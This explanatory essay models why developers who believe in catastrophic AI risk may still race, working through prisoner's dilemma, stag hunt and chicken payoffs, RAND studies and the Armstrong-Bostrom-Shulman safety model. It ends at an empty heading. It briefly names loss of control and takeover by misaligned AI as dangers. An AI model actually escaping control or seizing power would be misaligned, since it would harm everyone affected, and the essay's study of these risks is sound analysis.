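# Why AI developers who believe in catastrophic risk may still race: models and evidence

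## The claim and the game theory behind it

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be the first to build more capable artificial intelligence, for rewards ranging from profit to military dominance. Some aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most jobs, and others for superintelligence, which would outperform people at almost any intellectual task. The same technology could lead to catastrophe if someone used it to design a biological weapon, great powers went to war over it, or developers lost control of a system whose goals differed from theirs. Racing adds to the danger if developers get ahead partly by diverting effort from safety, as most people who model these races assume.

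Many people expect the racers to hold back once they all accept that danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the strongest version of this claim in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their 2025 book. They argue that a country that seriously understood the threat would have no incentive to rush ahead, and would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. They point to North Korea, which flouted international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the same site, says the main obstacle to stopping is that world leaders don't realise the danger. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, offered a milder version on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He predicted that AI companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI starts to feel powerful, and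 said he already saw fierce competitors beginning to collaborate on it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake, so any arms-control deal would be unstable. The 2026 online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument in order to dispute it.

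The question is practical because some of the people in the race already say they believe in the danger. Another essay, *An easy coordination problem*, names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and asks what would go wrong if the four decided to pause together.

### Belief, preference and action

Believing in the risk, wanting everyone to slow down, and slowing down oneself are different things, though the expectation that believers will slow down treats them as one. A person who believes in the risk can still want the race to go on, or can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still carry on at full speed.

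Suppose a company head puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent but also expects advanced AI to cure ageing in time to save her own life. A reader commenting on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* raised the possibility that real decision-makers think this way. She may well prefer that she and her rivals race fast and riskily rather than slowly and safely. Game theorists call a contest a "deadlock" when both sides would rather race together than hold back together, which can happen even when both judge the danger correctly.

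A side that wants a slowdown may still keep racing because its rival might not stop. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about a 2026 modelling paper, sums up the usual policy argument before questioning it: "If we stop and they don’t, they win everything". A government can accept that argument and still wish that both sides would stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might be reckless enough to build superintelligence if it offered its creator a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. How reckless that would be depends on how bad the state considers the catastrophe. If the present situation is scored as 0, victory as +1 and catastrophe as −D, the expected value of the gamble is 0.95 − 0.05D, which is positive when D is below 19. A government that considers the catastrophe ten times as bad as victory is good would therefore take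 the gamble, even if it fully accepted the 5 percent estimate.

They answer that the real odds are nothing like this, and that building superintelligence with anything like present knowledge would be suicide. If leaders believed that, none of them would take the gamble. But the expectation then depends on leaders coming to believe that disaster is very likely, which is a much stronger belief than that AI could be catastrophic.

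### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that records how good an outcome is for that player, all things considered. It can reflect money, security, fear of death or concern for other people. Often only the order of the numbers matters.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, since neither wants to be the only one to switch sides. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be good for any player.

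The best-known game with a bad equilibrium is the prisoner's dilemma. Mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of a prosecutor who tempts two prisoners to inform on each other. Here the players are two AI developers, A and B, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
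| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, and each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both held back. Any game has this structure if T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for racing against a rival who holds back, R (reward) is the payoff when both hold back, P (punishment) is the payoff when both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) is the payoff for holding back alone.

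This can happen even when both players know the exact risk of disaster and dread it, because the payoff of 1 can already include a serious risk. Trust doesn't help either, since A would get more by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997, revised 2025) explains that the argument needs each player to know only its own payoffs.

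The stag hunt looks similar and behaves differently. In the fable, which goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The encyclopedia gives these payoffs, with holding back in the place of hunting the stag and racing in the place of hunting the hare:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

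Now joint restraint has the highest payoff (R exceeds T and P, which both exceed S). If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both equilibria, and both players prefer joint restraint.

A and B can still end up racing. Let q be the probability A gives to B holding back. A's expected payoff is 4q from holding back and 3 from racing, so A holds back only if q is above three quarters. A player that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, will race. Game theorists call racing the risk-dominant equilibrium when T + P is larger than R + S, as it is here (6 against 4).

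More rivals make the problem worse. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each independently 90 percent likely to hold back, and restraint is worthwhile only if all four do. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. This is below the three-quarters threshold, so the developer races even though it thinks each rival will probably hold back.

Shared belief in the danger therefore promotes restraint more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is not enough. Each player must also believe that the others will hold back, and that the others expect the same of it. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study of two countries, found that in every game it analysed, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. The study therefore emphasises ways for each country to verify what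 the other is doing.

Writers on AI disagree about which game the race resembles. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues use a single model that can produce either game, depending on how large the shared loss is compared with the advantage of being first.

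### Losses that fall on everyone

These catastrophes would harm every player, whoever causes them. Economists call harm that one party's action imposes on others an externality. The classic example is the common pasture Garrett Hardin described in *Science* in 1968. Each herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the income from it, but everyone shares the damage to the grass, so together they add more cows than the pasture can support.

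If N players share a loss equally, each counts only one Nth of the damage it does. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100, split equally among five AI developers. Skipping a safety test saves a developer 0.5 and raises the probability of disaster by one percentage point, which adds 1 to the group's expected loss. The developer bears 0.2 of that and ignores the other 0.8, which is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from one player's speed that falls on others. Because the 0.5 it saves exceeds the 0.2 it expects to lose, the developer skips the test, and so do the other four. The probability of disaster has then risen by five points, so each developer has saved 0.5 but expects to lose 1, and all five are worse off than if they had all run the test. This is a five-player prisoner's dilemma, and each developer could have calculated the outcome beforehand.

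The phrase "one Nth" can mislead when the disaster is lethal, because a developer's own loss does not shrink as more developers join the race. If ten developers each stand to lose 20, each would count a tenth of the total damage, but its own stake would still be 20. Adding developers increases the harm to others that each one ignores. The ignored harm to the public is larger still, because the disaster would fall on billions of people who are not players in the game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that a disaster affects firms only by ending their profits, and they note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted some of the loss to society.

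### Danger over time

A single probability of disaster suits a game with one move. Development goes on for years, so models that follow it over time instead use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a month. The chance of getting through twelve months without disaster is 0.99^12, or about 0.886, so the chance of disaster within the year is about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the later months matter only if the earlier ones passed safely. Over ten years, the same hazard gives about a 70 percent chance of disaster.

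Fudenberg and Koh model catastrophe as a hazard that changes over time, so the chance of surviving until time t is exp(−Λ), where Λ is the integral of the hazard up to t. The hazard is zero while the most capable AI stays within what safety research can handle, and it stays the same or rises as capabilities pull further ahead. A firm can therefore lower the danger by slowing down, which it could not do if the probability of catastrophe were fixed.

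A hazard also reduces the value of a firm's future profits. Suppose a firm discounts future profit at 10 percent a year. A steady profit of 1 a year, forever, is then worth 1/0.10, or 10. If racing adds a hazard of 12 percent a year of a disaster that would end the firm, the same profit is worth 1/(0.10 + 0.12), about 4.5, so racing would have to raise yearly profit by a factor of more than 2.2 to be worthwhile. A purely selfish firm that takes the danger seriously therefore has some reason to hold back, but a large enough prize can outweigh it.

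### What it means for players to believe

In most of these models, players who fully believe in the risk all know the probability of disaster, use the same figure for it, and count the disaster as a loss in their own payoffs. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that have the same information and perceive the risk the same way, and they subtract a loss from both countries' payoffs if either one accelerates.

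Developers' real beliefs are less precise than those in game-theoretic models. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Amodei and Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero" and Hassabis that it is probably not negligible. A developer who believes only that the risk is "not zero" cannot work out whether racing is worthwhile. People can also sincerely hold a belief but give it little weight when making a decision.

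The strong assumption is useful, though, because it rules out ignorance, denial and disagreement about the odds as causes of racing. If players in such a model still race, the modeller can look for the cause in the payoffs or in what the players know about each other.

### What models, experiments and conduct can show

One consistent model in which believers race is enough to refute the claim that shared belief must produce restraint. Predicting what the United States and China will do also requires evidence that the model's assumptions hold, which the model itself cannot provide. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI and that the two countries have identical payoffs, and they list these among the assumptions that could change the result. Other models, starting with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of rival teams, make different assumptions.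 A finding that holds under several sets of assumptions deserves more confidence than one that depends on a single set.

In the first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into the constant defection that theory prescribed. John Nash, who had devised the equilibrium concept, replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played only once, and that nobody could be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves. His objection also applies to experiments on AI races, because what they show about real races depends on whether the laboratory game matches the real one. Strategy exercises, in which participants act as governments or companies, come closer to the real roles, but the participants don't risk losing a company or their lives.

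Developers and governments make these decisions with real stakes, but there is no control group to compare them with. Observers have to infer their beliefs from their statements, and they may have reasons to overstate or understate the danger. Their conduct is also weak evidence of which game they are playing, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Katja Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good for the racers even on selfish grounds. Some of them may therefore have misjudged their own payoffs.

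## Race or hold back: two-player games and the level of risk that changes them

Whether two AI developers who believe in catastrophic risk face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt can depend on how large they think the risk is. The simplest model of this comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher with the username ikaxas posted on the forum LessWrong in late July or early August 2026.

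### Where the game changes

Two players each choose to build superintelligence or hold back. A player who builds alone wins the race, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. If the winner keeps control of its AI, the winner gains W and the other player loses W. With probability q, the winner loses control, and each player loses D in the resulting disaster. If neither builds, both get 0.

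A lone builder therefore expects (1 − q)W − qD, compared with 0 if it holds back along with its rival. Building is better if (1 − q)W is larger than qD, or equivalently if q is below W/(W + D). In the author's main example, the disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, so D = 9W and the threshold is 10 percent. The table shows player A's expected payoffs in that example, with W set to 1, for one risk below the threshold and one above it.

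| | Formula | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A builds alone | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −qD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| A holds back alone | −(1 − q)W − qD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5 percent risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether B holds back (0.50 against 0) or builds (−0.45 against −1.40), but both would rather both hold back (0 each) than both build (−0.45 each). At 20 percent, the game is a stag hunt, because A would lose by building if B holds back but would still rather build if B builds.

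The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to W. If the disaster is 99 times as bad as victory is good, which the author finds plausible, the threshold is 1 percent. If the two are equally large, it is 50 percent.

This explains most of the author's disagreement with Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates. Ash argued that nuclear deterrence works because countries can build the weapons without firing them. On the safety advocates' view, he said, making AGI is the same as "firing" it, so a country that holds back has no way to retaliate. He concluded that deterrence needs a probability of doom "well north of 50%". The author replies that this is true only if D is no larger than W. In this model, builders are deterred by the chance that their own AI will destroy them, so retaliation isn't needed.

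Ash may think victory is worth more. One commenter on the post noted that a winner who could use the resources of the whole reachable universe to promote its own values might consider W at least as large as D, but doubted that real decision-makers reason that way.

A commenter on *Non-exhaustive list of posts I want to write at some point* suggested that people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma may only mean that each side's best move depends on what the others do. That is true of a stag hunt but not of a prisoner's dilemma.

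### How much trust restraint requires

Above the threshold, A no longer gains by building if its rival holds back. If the rival builds, A still gains by building too, because the danger exists either way and holding back would only let the rival win. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium at every q below 1.

Let r be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Building improves A's position in the race by (1 − q)W whether it takes A from a standstill to victory, because B holds back, or from certain defeat to an even contest, because B builds. But building adds qD to A's expected loss only if B holds back, since otherwise B creates the danger anyway. Holding back is therefore at least as good for A as building only if r × qD is at least (1 − q)W, or equivalently if r is at least (1 − q)W/(qD).

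The next table applies that formula. The percentages are arithmetic from the post's payoffs, and its author doesn't give them.

| Risk of disaster (q) | D = W | D = 9W | D = 99W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | A always builds | A always builds | 49% |
| 5% | A always builds | A always builds | 19% |
| 10% | A always builds | 100% | 9% |
| 12% | A always builds | 81% | 7% |
| 20% | A always builds | 44% | 4% |
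| 50% | 100% | 11% | 1% |

A player who puts the risk of disaster at 12 percent, and considers disaster nine times as bad as victory is good, must be about 81 percent sure that its rival will hold back to do so itself. If it puts the risk at 20 percent, it needs to be only about 44 percent sure. Just above the threshold, a small increase in the estimated risk greatly reduces the confidence required, and further increases reduce it less.

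The post argues that cooperation with China should be possible given the company leaders' own beliefs, since some of them put the risk at 10 percent or more. At 10 percent, with D = 9W, a leader would need to be certain that the rival would comply. The argument is much stronger with D = 99W, where 9 percent confidence in the rival's compliance is enough. The post acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

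Players who lack that confidence build something that each expects will leave them worse off. In the first table, mutual racing at a 20 percent risk gives each player −1.80. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found a similar outcome in a model of competing firms. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

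Ash shows that the cost of losing does not affect the threshold, because nobody loses the race when both players hold back, and a lone builder cannot lose it. But the cost of losing does affect how confident a player must be that the other will hold back. With D = 9W and a risk of 20 percent, raising the cost of losing from W to 5W raises the required confidence from 44 to about 71 percent. A government that dreads domination by its rival can therefore agree that the game is a stag hunt and still find restraint too risky.

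A company may lose much less by coming second. If it loses nothing and D is still 9W, then whenever the risk is below about 5 percent, the game becomes a deadlock and neither player would gain from a treaty.

At the other extreme, the model supports Yudkowsky and Soares. If both players put the risk at 95 percent and D = 9W, each needs less than 1 percent confidence that the other will hold back in order to do the same. If disaster is certain, holding back is never the worse choice. In this game, a shared belief that disaster is very likely comes close to guaranteeing restraint, but a shared belief in a 10 or 15 percent risk does not.

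### Slowing down instead of stopping

A choice between building and not building suits a debate about a ban, but the RAND study by Abraham and colleagues models the pace of development. Two countries choose simultaneously, and only once, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which is faster because it takes resources away from reducing risks. Whatever they choose, exactly one country will develop AGI. That country receives a first-mover payoff, V₁, and the other receives a second-mover payoff, V₂, from adopting the technology later (the study calls these A and B). If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below 50 percent. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

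If the rival stays at baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c. If c is larger, mutual baseline development is also an equilibrium, and both countries prefer it to mutual acceleration. If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, so mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases.

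For example, let V₁ be 100, V₂ be 20 and x be 0.3. Acceleration then gains 0.2 × 80 = 16. With c at 10, both countries accelerate. With c at 25, both can stay at baseline, but each must be at least 64 percent sure that the other will do so (16 divided by 25). If the second mover received 60 instead of 20, the gain would fall to 8, and joint restraint would be stable even with c at 10. Sharing the benefits of AGI could therefore make restraint stable, as a stronger belief in the danger could.

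Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not arrive, and the countries collect an interim return from the AI they have so far. Suppose first that each country fixes its pace for good. Write C for the return when both stay at baseline and F for the return to a country that accelerates alone. Joint baseline development is then an equilibrium if

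((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) − c) < C − F.

If restraint brings higher returns than racing before AGI arrives, so that C is above F, a long wait for AGI helps to hold the countries back, because those returns add up. The opposite seems at least as likely, since a faster country may well earn more from its AI in that period. If p = 0.9, which means AGI takes ten rounds on average, and F exceeds C by 2, then with the figures above c must be larger than 34 to make restraint stable, compared with 16 in the single-round game. Ordinary commercial returns can therefore lead two countries to race for years when they would have held back in a single decisive round.

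The result improves if the countries can react to each other. In a "grim trigger" strategy, both stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. A country that cheats gets a head start for only one round, and that head start matters only if AGI arrives in that round. The threat of punishment therefore weakens as AGI gets closer. Suppose c = 10, which made the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma, and each country's interim return is 3 when both stay at baseline, 2 when both accelerate and 4 when it accelerates alone. The agreement holds with p = 0.9 but collapses with p = 0.2, when AGI will probably arrive before anyone can punish cheating.

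Punishment also requires each country to notice that the other has accelerated, which is another reason for verification. The repeated model assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive in every round, however fast the countries go, so acceleration changes who gets AGI first but not when. The study also raises the possibility that rushing causes small accidents and a public backlash that slows the country down. If rushing lowered a country's chance of being first, restraint would be its best choice whatever the rival did, though the study calls this unlikely. Tan's *The Suicide Region* replaces the fixed danger and separate rounds with a race in continuous time, in which the danger arises within the model.

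In a second RAND paper, by Root, the United States and China can harm each other's projects as well as advance their own. In the paper's first game, mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and each addition makes the competition worse. In the first study, by contrast, repeated play with a grim trigger can sustain cooperation, so repetition alone does not determine whether rivals will cooperate.

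Root identifies possible conditions for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate from misuse, misalignment or the spread of the technology. That cooperation would support nonproliferation, so two great powers could agree to keep AGI away from everyone else and still race each other.

### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with their own survival. They argue that the same assumptions imply that racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

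The first is war. A superintelligence that could disable a rival's nuclear forces would threaten that rival's existence, so the rival might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no reason to race. It could also avoid war by keeping the project secret, but a project that size would be hard to hide. Finally, rivals might not attack if they thought they could win the race, but they would have to be so close behind that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

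The second is loss of control. To gain a decisive advantage over other militaries and other AI systems, a project's AI would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving researchers little time to work out how to control it. The third is that success would give enormous power to whoever ran the project. This would make a coup in the winning country far more likely, even if that country were a democracy.

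In the first model's terms, war and loss of control raise q, and the threat to democracy lowers W. W is also small for a state that wants only to survive, so its threshold is low. Katzke and Futerman conclude that such states face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They add that, to hold back, a state needs only a certain minimum confidence in its rival, and that this minimum falls as mutual racing becomes worse compared with mutual restraint. Verification could then be far from perfect and still be enough.

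A state can hold back without being certain that its rival will too, but how confident it must be depends on payoffs that the paper does not settle. In the paper's illustrative game, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should cooperate if it is more than about 11 percent confident that its rival will. But the paper also describes a United States that is close to building superintelligence, expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it does, and expects a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. This United States considers Chinese dominance as disastrous as losing control, so it builds because 10 percent is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build.

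Both figures (11 and 90 percent) are calculated from the payoffs in a single paper, and the two sides are arguing mostly about the gap between them. The lone defector in the first game does much worse than under joint cooperation, while the lone builder in the second faces only a 10 percent risk. If the chance of war and the threat of a coup raised a lone builder's total risk of ruin to 50 percent, it would need 50 percent confidence rather than 90. The optimism about verification therefore depends on all three dangers being large.

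Katzke and Futerman's practical case for verification draws on research into why arms control is rare. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying but not so much that they learn its military secrets. This is easiest when a technology's military and civilian versions look different and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They argue that a superintelligence project would meet both because it would need enormous, visible data centres, but they acknowledge that distributed training or more efficient algorithms could change this. If a country could quickly switch its ordinary data centres to developing superintelligence, inspectors would have to monitor the whole AI industry, which Katzke and Futerman think is unworkable.

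Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also argue that racing is against every country's self-interest. They first set out the racer's view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone racer gets 4, mutual restraint gives each side 3, mutual racing gives each 2 and a lone holdout gets 0. Then they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers they describe. This leaves the order of the payoffs unchanged, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma and each side still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Their argument therefore has to succeed on other grounds.

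Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five separate dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls AGI, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that add up to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that do what their users ask. Technical work on alignment, meaning making AI act as its developers intend, would remove only the first. If each danger had a 5 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. With D = 9W, a government that considered only takeover would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that considered all five would be in a stag hunt. These figures are only illustrative, since the real dangers vary in severity and may not be independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that reducing one danger may increase another. AI that reliably obeys its owners, for example, is less likely to take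 over but more useful to a dictator.

They also answer the argument that racing helps safety by giving researchers more capable systems to study. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each level of capability before the next arrives. Tests for dangerous capabilities also do little good if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a test comes back positive. And some protections, such as legislation or an agreement between the United States and China, take time, and better AI cannot easily speed them up.

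Their other main argument is that the prize may be smaller than racers think, because a small lead may not be enough for domination. A developer might need AI fifteen generations ahead of its rival's, while racers imagine that one would be enough. Leads of that size are hard to keep, because states can steal a company's model or sabotage its data centres. A smaller prize lowers the payoff for racing alone, which must fall from 4 to below 3 to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

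### Can a country break out of an agreement?

Aschenbrenner objects that a deal may not hold once it is signed. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argues that "breakout" is too easy if the race is tight. A country could leave the agreement, set off an intelligence explosion (in which AI rapidly improves AI) and gain a decisive advantage before the others caught up. He says countries would have an incentive to do this and would fear that others will, and he points out that climate treaties, which he considers a far easier problem, have gone badly.

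A government has an incentive to break out against a complying rival only if it puts the risk below the threshold. If it puts the risk at 20 percent and considers disaster nine times as bad as victory is good, it has no such incentive. But fear that the rival will cheat remains a reason to break out at any risk short of certainty, and here Aschenbrenner's argument is strong. At a risk of 12 percent, a government that thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that its rival is cheating should break out itself. The rival can work this out, which gives it a reason to be suspicious in turn.

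The comparison with climate treaties is weaker. A country's own emissions cause only a small part of the climate damage it suffers, so it has a reason to emit no matter what other countries do. But above the threshold, a country that builds superintelligence alone makes itself worse off.

If a breakout takes a year or more, inspectors may notice, and rivals can restart their own programmes or threaten an attack. If it takes a few weeks, rivals have no time to respond, but the country that breaks out has almost no time to make its AI safe. Katzke and Futerman make this last point about any sudden jump in capability. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a breakout that is too fast for rivals to stop and safe enough to be worth attempting. A government could believe that such a breakout is possible, especially if it thought its own engineers were unusually good, and none of these models shows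 that it would be wrong.

His condition that the race be tight also fits the repeated RAND game, where agreements weaken as AGI gets closer. An agreement that works when AGI seems ten years away could fail when both countries think it is months away, even if neither has changed its mind about the danger.

### Three assumptions about the players and the danger

All these games assume that both players hold the same beliefs. Suppose instead that A puts the risk at 5 percent and B puts it at 20 percent, with D = 9W for both. A will build regardless of what B does. B would have been willing to hold back, but it knows A's estimate, so it builds too and expects −1.80 instead of −2.60. One player below the threshold is enough to make both race. The same happens if A also puts the risk at 20 percent but B wrongly thinks A puts it at 5 percent. This is why Abraham and colleagues ask for common knowledge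 of the risk, meaning that each side knows the other's assessment and knows that its own is known. So a worried government also has a selfish reason to share its evidence of danger with a rival.

A second assumption is that one player wins outright. If a lead has only an even chance of being decisive, the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing both halve. With D = 9W, the threshold falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent, and the confidence that a player needs at a 12 percent risk falls from 81 to 41 percent. Doubts about decisive victory therefore favour restraint, but they also weaken one argument for it. The danger of war that Katzke and Futerman describe comes from rivals who expect to be dominated, and rivals who don't expect that have less reason to attack.

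The third assumption is that two racers are no more dangerous than one. In the LessWrong model this follows from the second assumption, because the first superintelligence defeats or prevents any later one, so only the winner's mistakes count. The author acknowledged in a reply to a comment that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, holding back could become the only equilibrium over a wide range of risks. For example, suppose each project has an independent 12 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone. If both build, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.88², or about 23 percent. With W = 1 and D = 9, a player whose rival builds gets about −2.03 by building and −1.96 by holding back. It should therefore hold back even though it will lose the race. This requires no trust in the rival, whereas the original model required 81 percent. When the dangers are independent, holding back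 is the better response to a rival who builds whenever q is above W/D, which is about 11 percent here.

The extra danger can also produce a different game. Suppose a lone builder faces a 5 percent risk, but two rivals racing each other cut corners and raise the risk to 20 percent. Building alone then gives 0.50, joint restraint gives 0, holding back alone gives −1.40 and mutual racing gives −1.80. Each player wants to build if the other holds back and to hold back if the other builds. Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Although both players believe in the danger, each has a reason to convince the other that it will not hold back.

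## How much safety teams give up to win: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In the games described so far, each side either races or holds back. Real developers also decide how careful to be: how long to test a system, how many researchers to assign to safety, whether to delay a release. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision for any number of rival teams. It first appeared as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several later models of AI races extend it.

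### The rules of the race

The model assumes that n teams are each trying to build the first AI, and that this AI will be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team. The danger depends only on the winner's safety level, because the other teams never finish.

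A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. At e = 0.4, it considers a rival's success 40 percent as bad as a disaster, and at e = 1 it considers the two equally bad. The paper leaves out higher values, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

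The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as rising from the lowest possible skill to the highest. If µ is 5, it helps only a fifth as much as that rise.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6. If both are fully safe, their scores are −0.2 and −0.4, so A wins and there is no disaster. But if B cuts its safety to 0.7, its score rises to −0.1 and it wins, with a 30 percent chance of disaster. A can retake the lead by cutting its own safety to 0.85. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach a Nash equilibrium in this way, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others and knowing the odds of disaster at each step.

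A team's carelessness harms it only if it wins, so a team that expects to lose risks little by cutting corners on safety, while a likely winner risks a lot. Much depends on what the teams know about their chances, so the paper solves the model under three different assumptions about information.

### Nobody knows anyone's capability

In the first case, a team doesn't know even its own capability. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it.

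Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win gains it es, and the cut gains it ε × es/µ in total. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

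s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ is at least en.

The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If there are two teams and µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. Each team has an even chance of winning, just as it would if both were fully safe, but its expected payoff is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

### Each team knows only its own capability

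In the second case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win, so it chooses more safety than a weak one. A team wins only if all n − 1 of its rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)^(n − 1).

The trade-off is the same as before, with one complication. Because stronger teams spend more on safety, the teams' scores are closer together than their capabilities, so a small cut overtakes more rivals. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the gain and the cost of a small cut are equal when

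(n − 1)es/(1 − s′) = x.

A safety level proportional to capability satisfies this equation:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or full safety if x is at least en − e + 1.

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1, and a team with 0.9 chooses 0.45. To find the overall probability of disaster, the authors average over all the capabilities the winner might have. If µ is below en − e + 1, the result is

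1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

If µ is larger, the strongest teams are fully safe and the probability of disaster is (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n). With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the first formula gives 67 percent.

### Everyone knows everyone's capability

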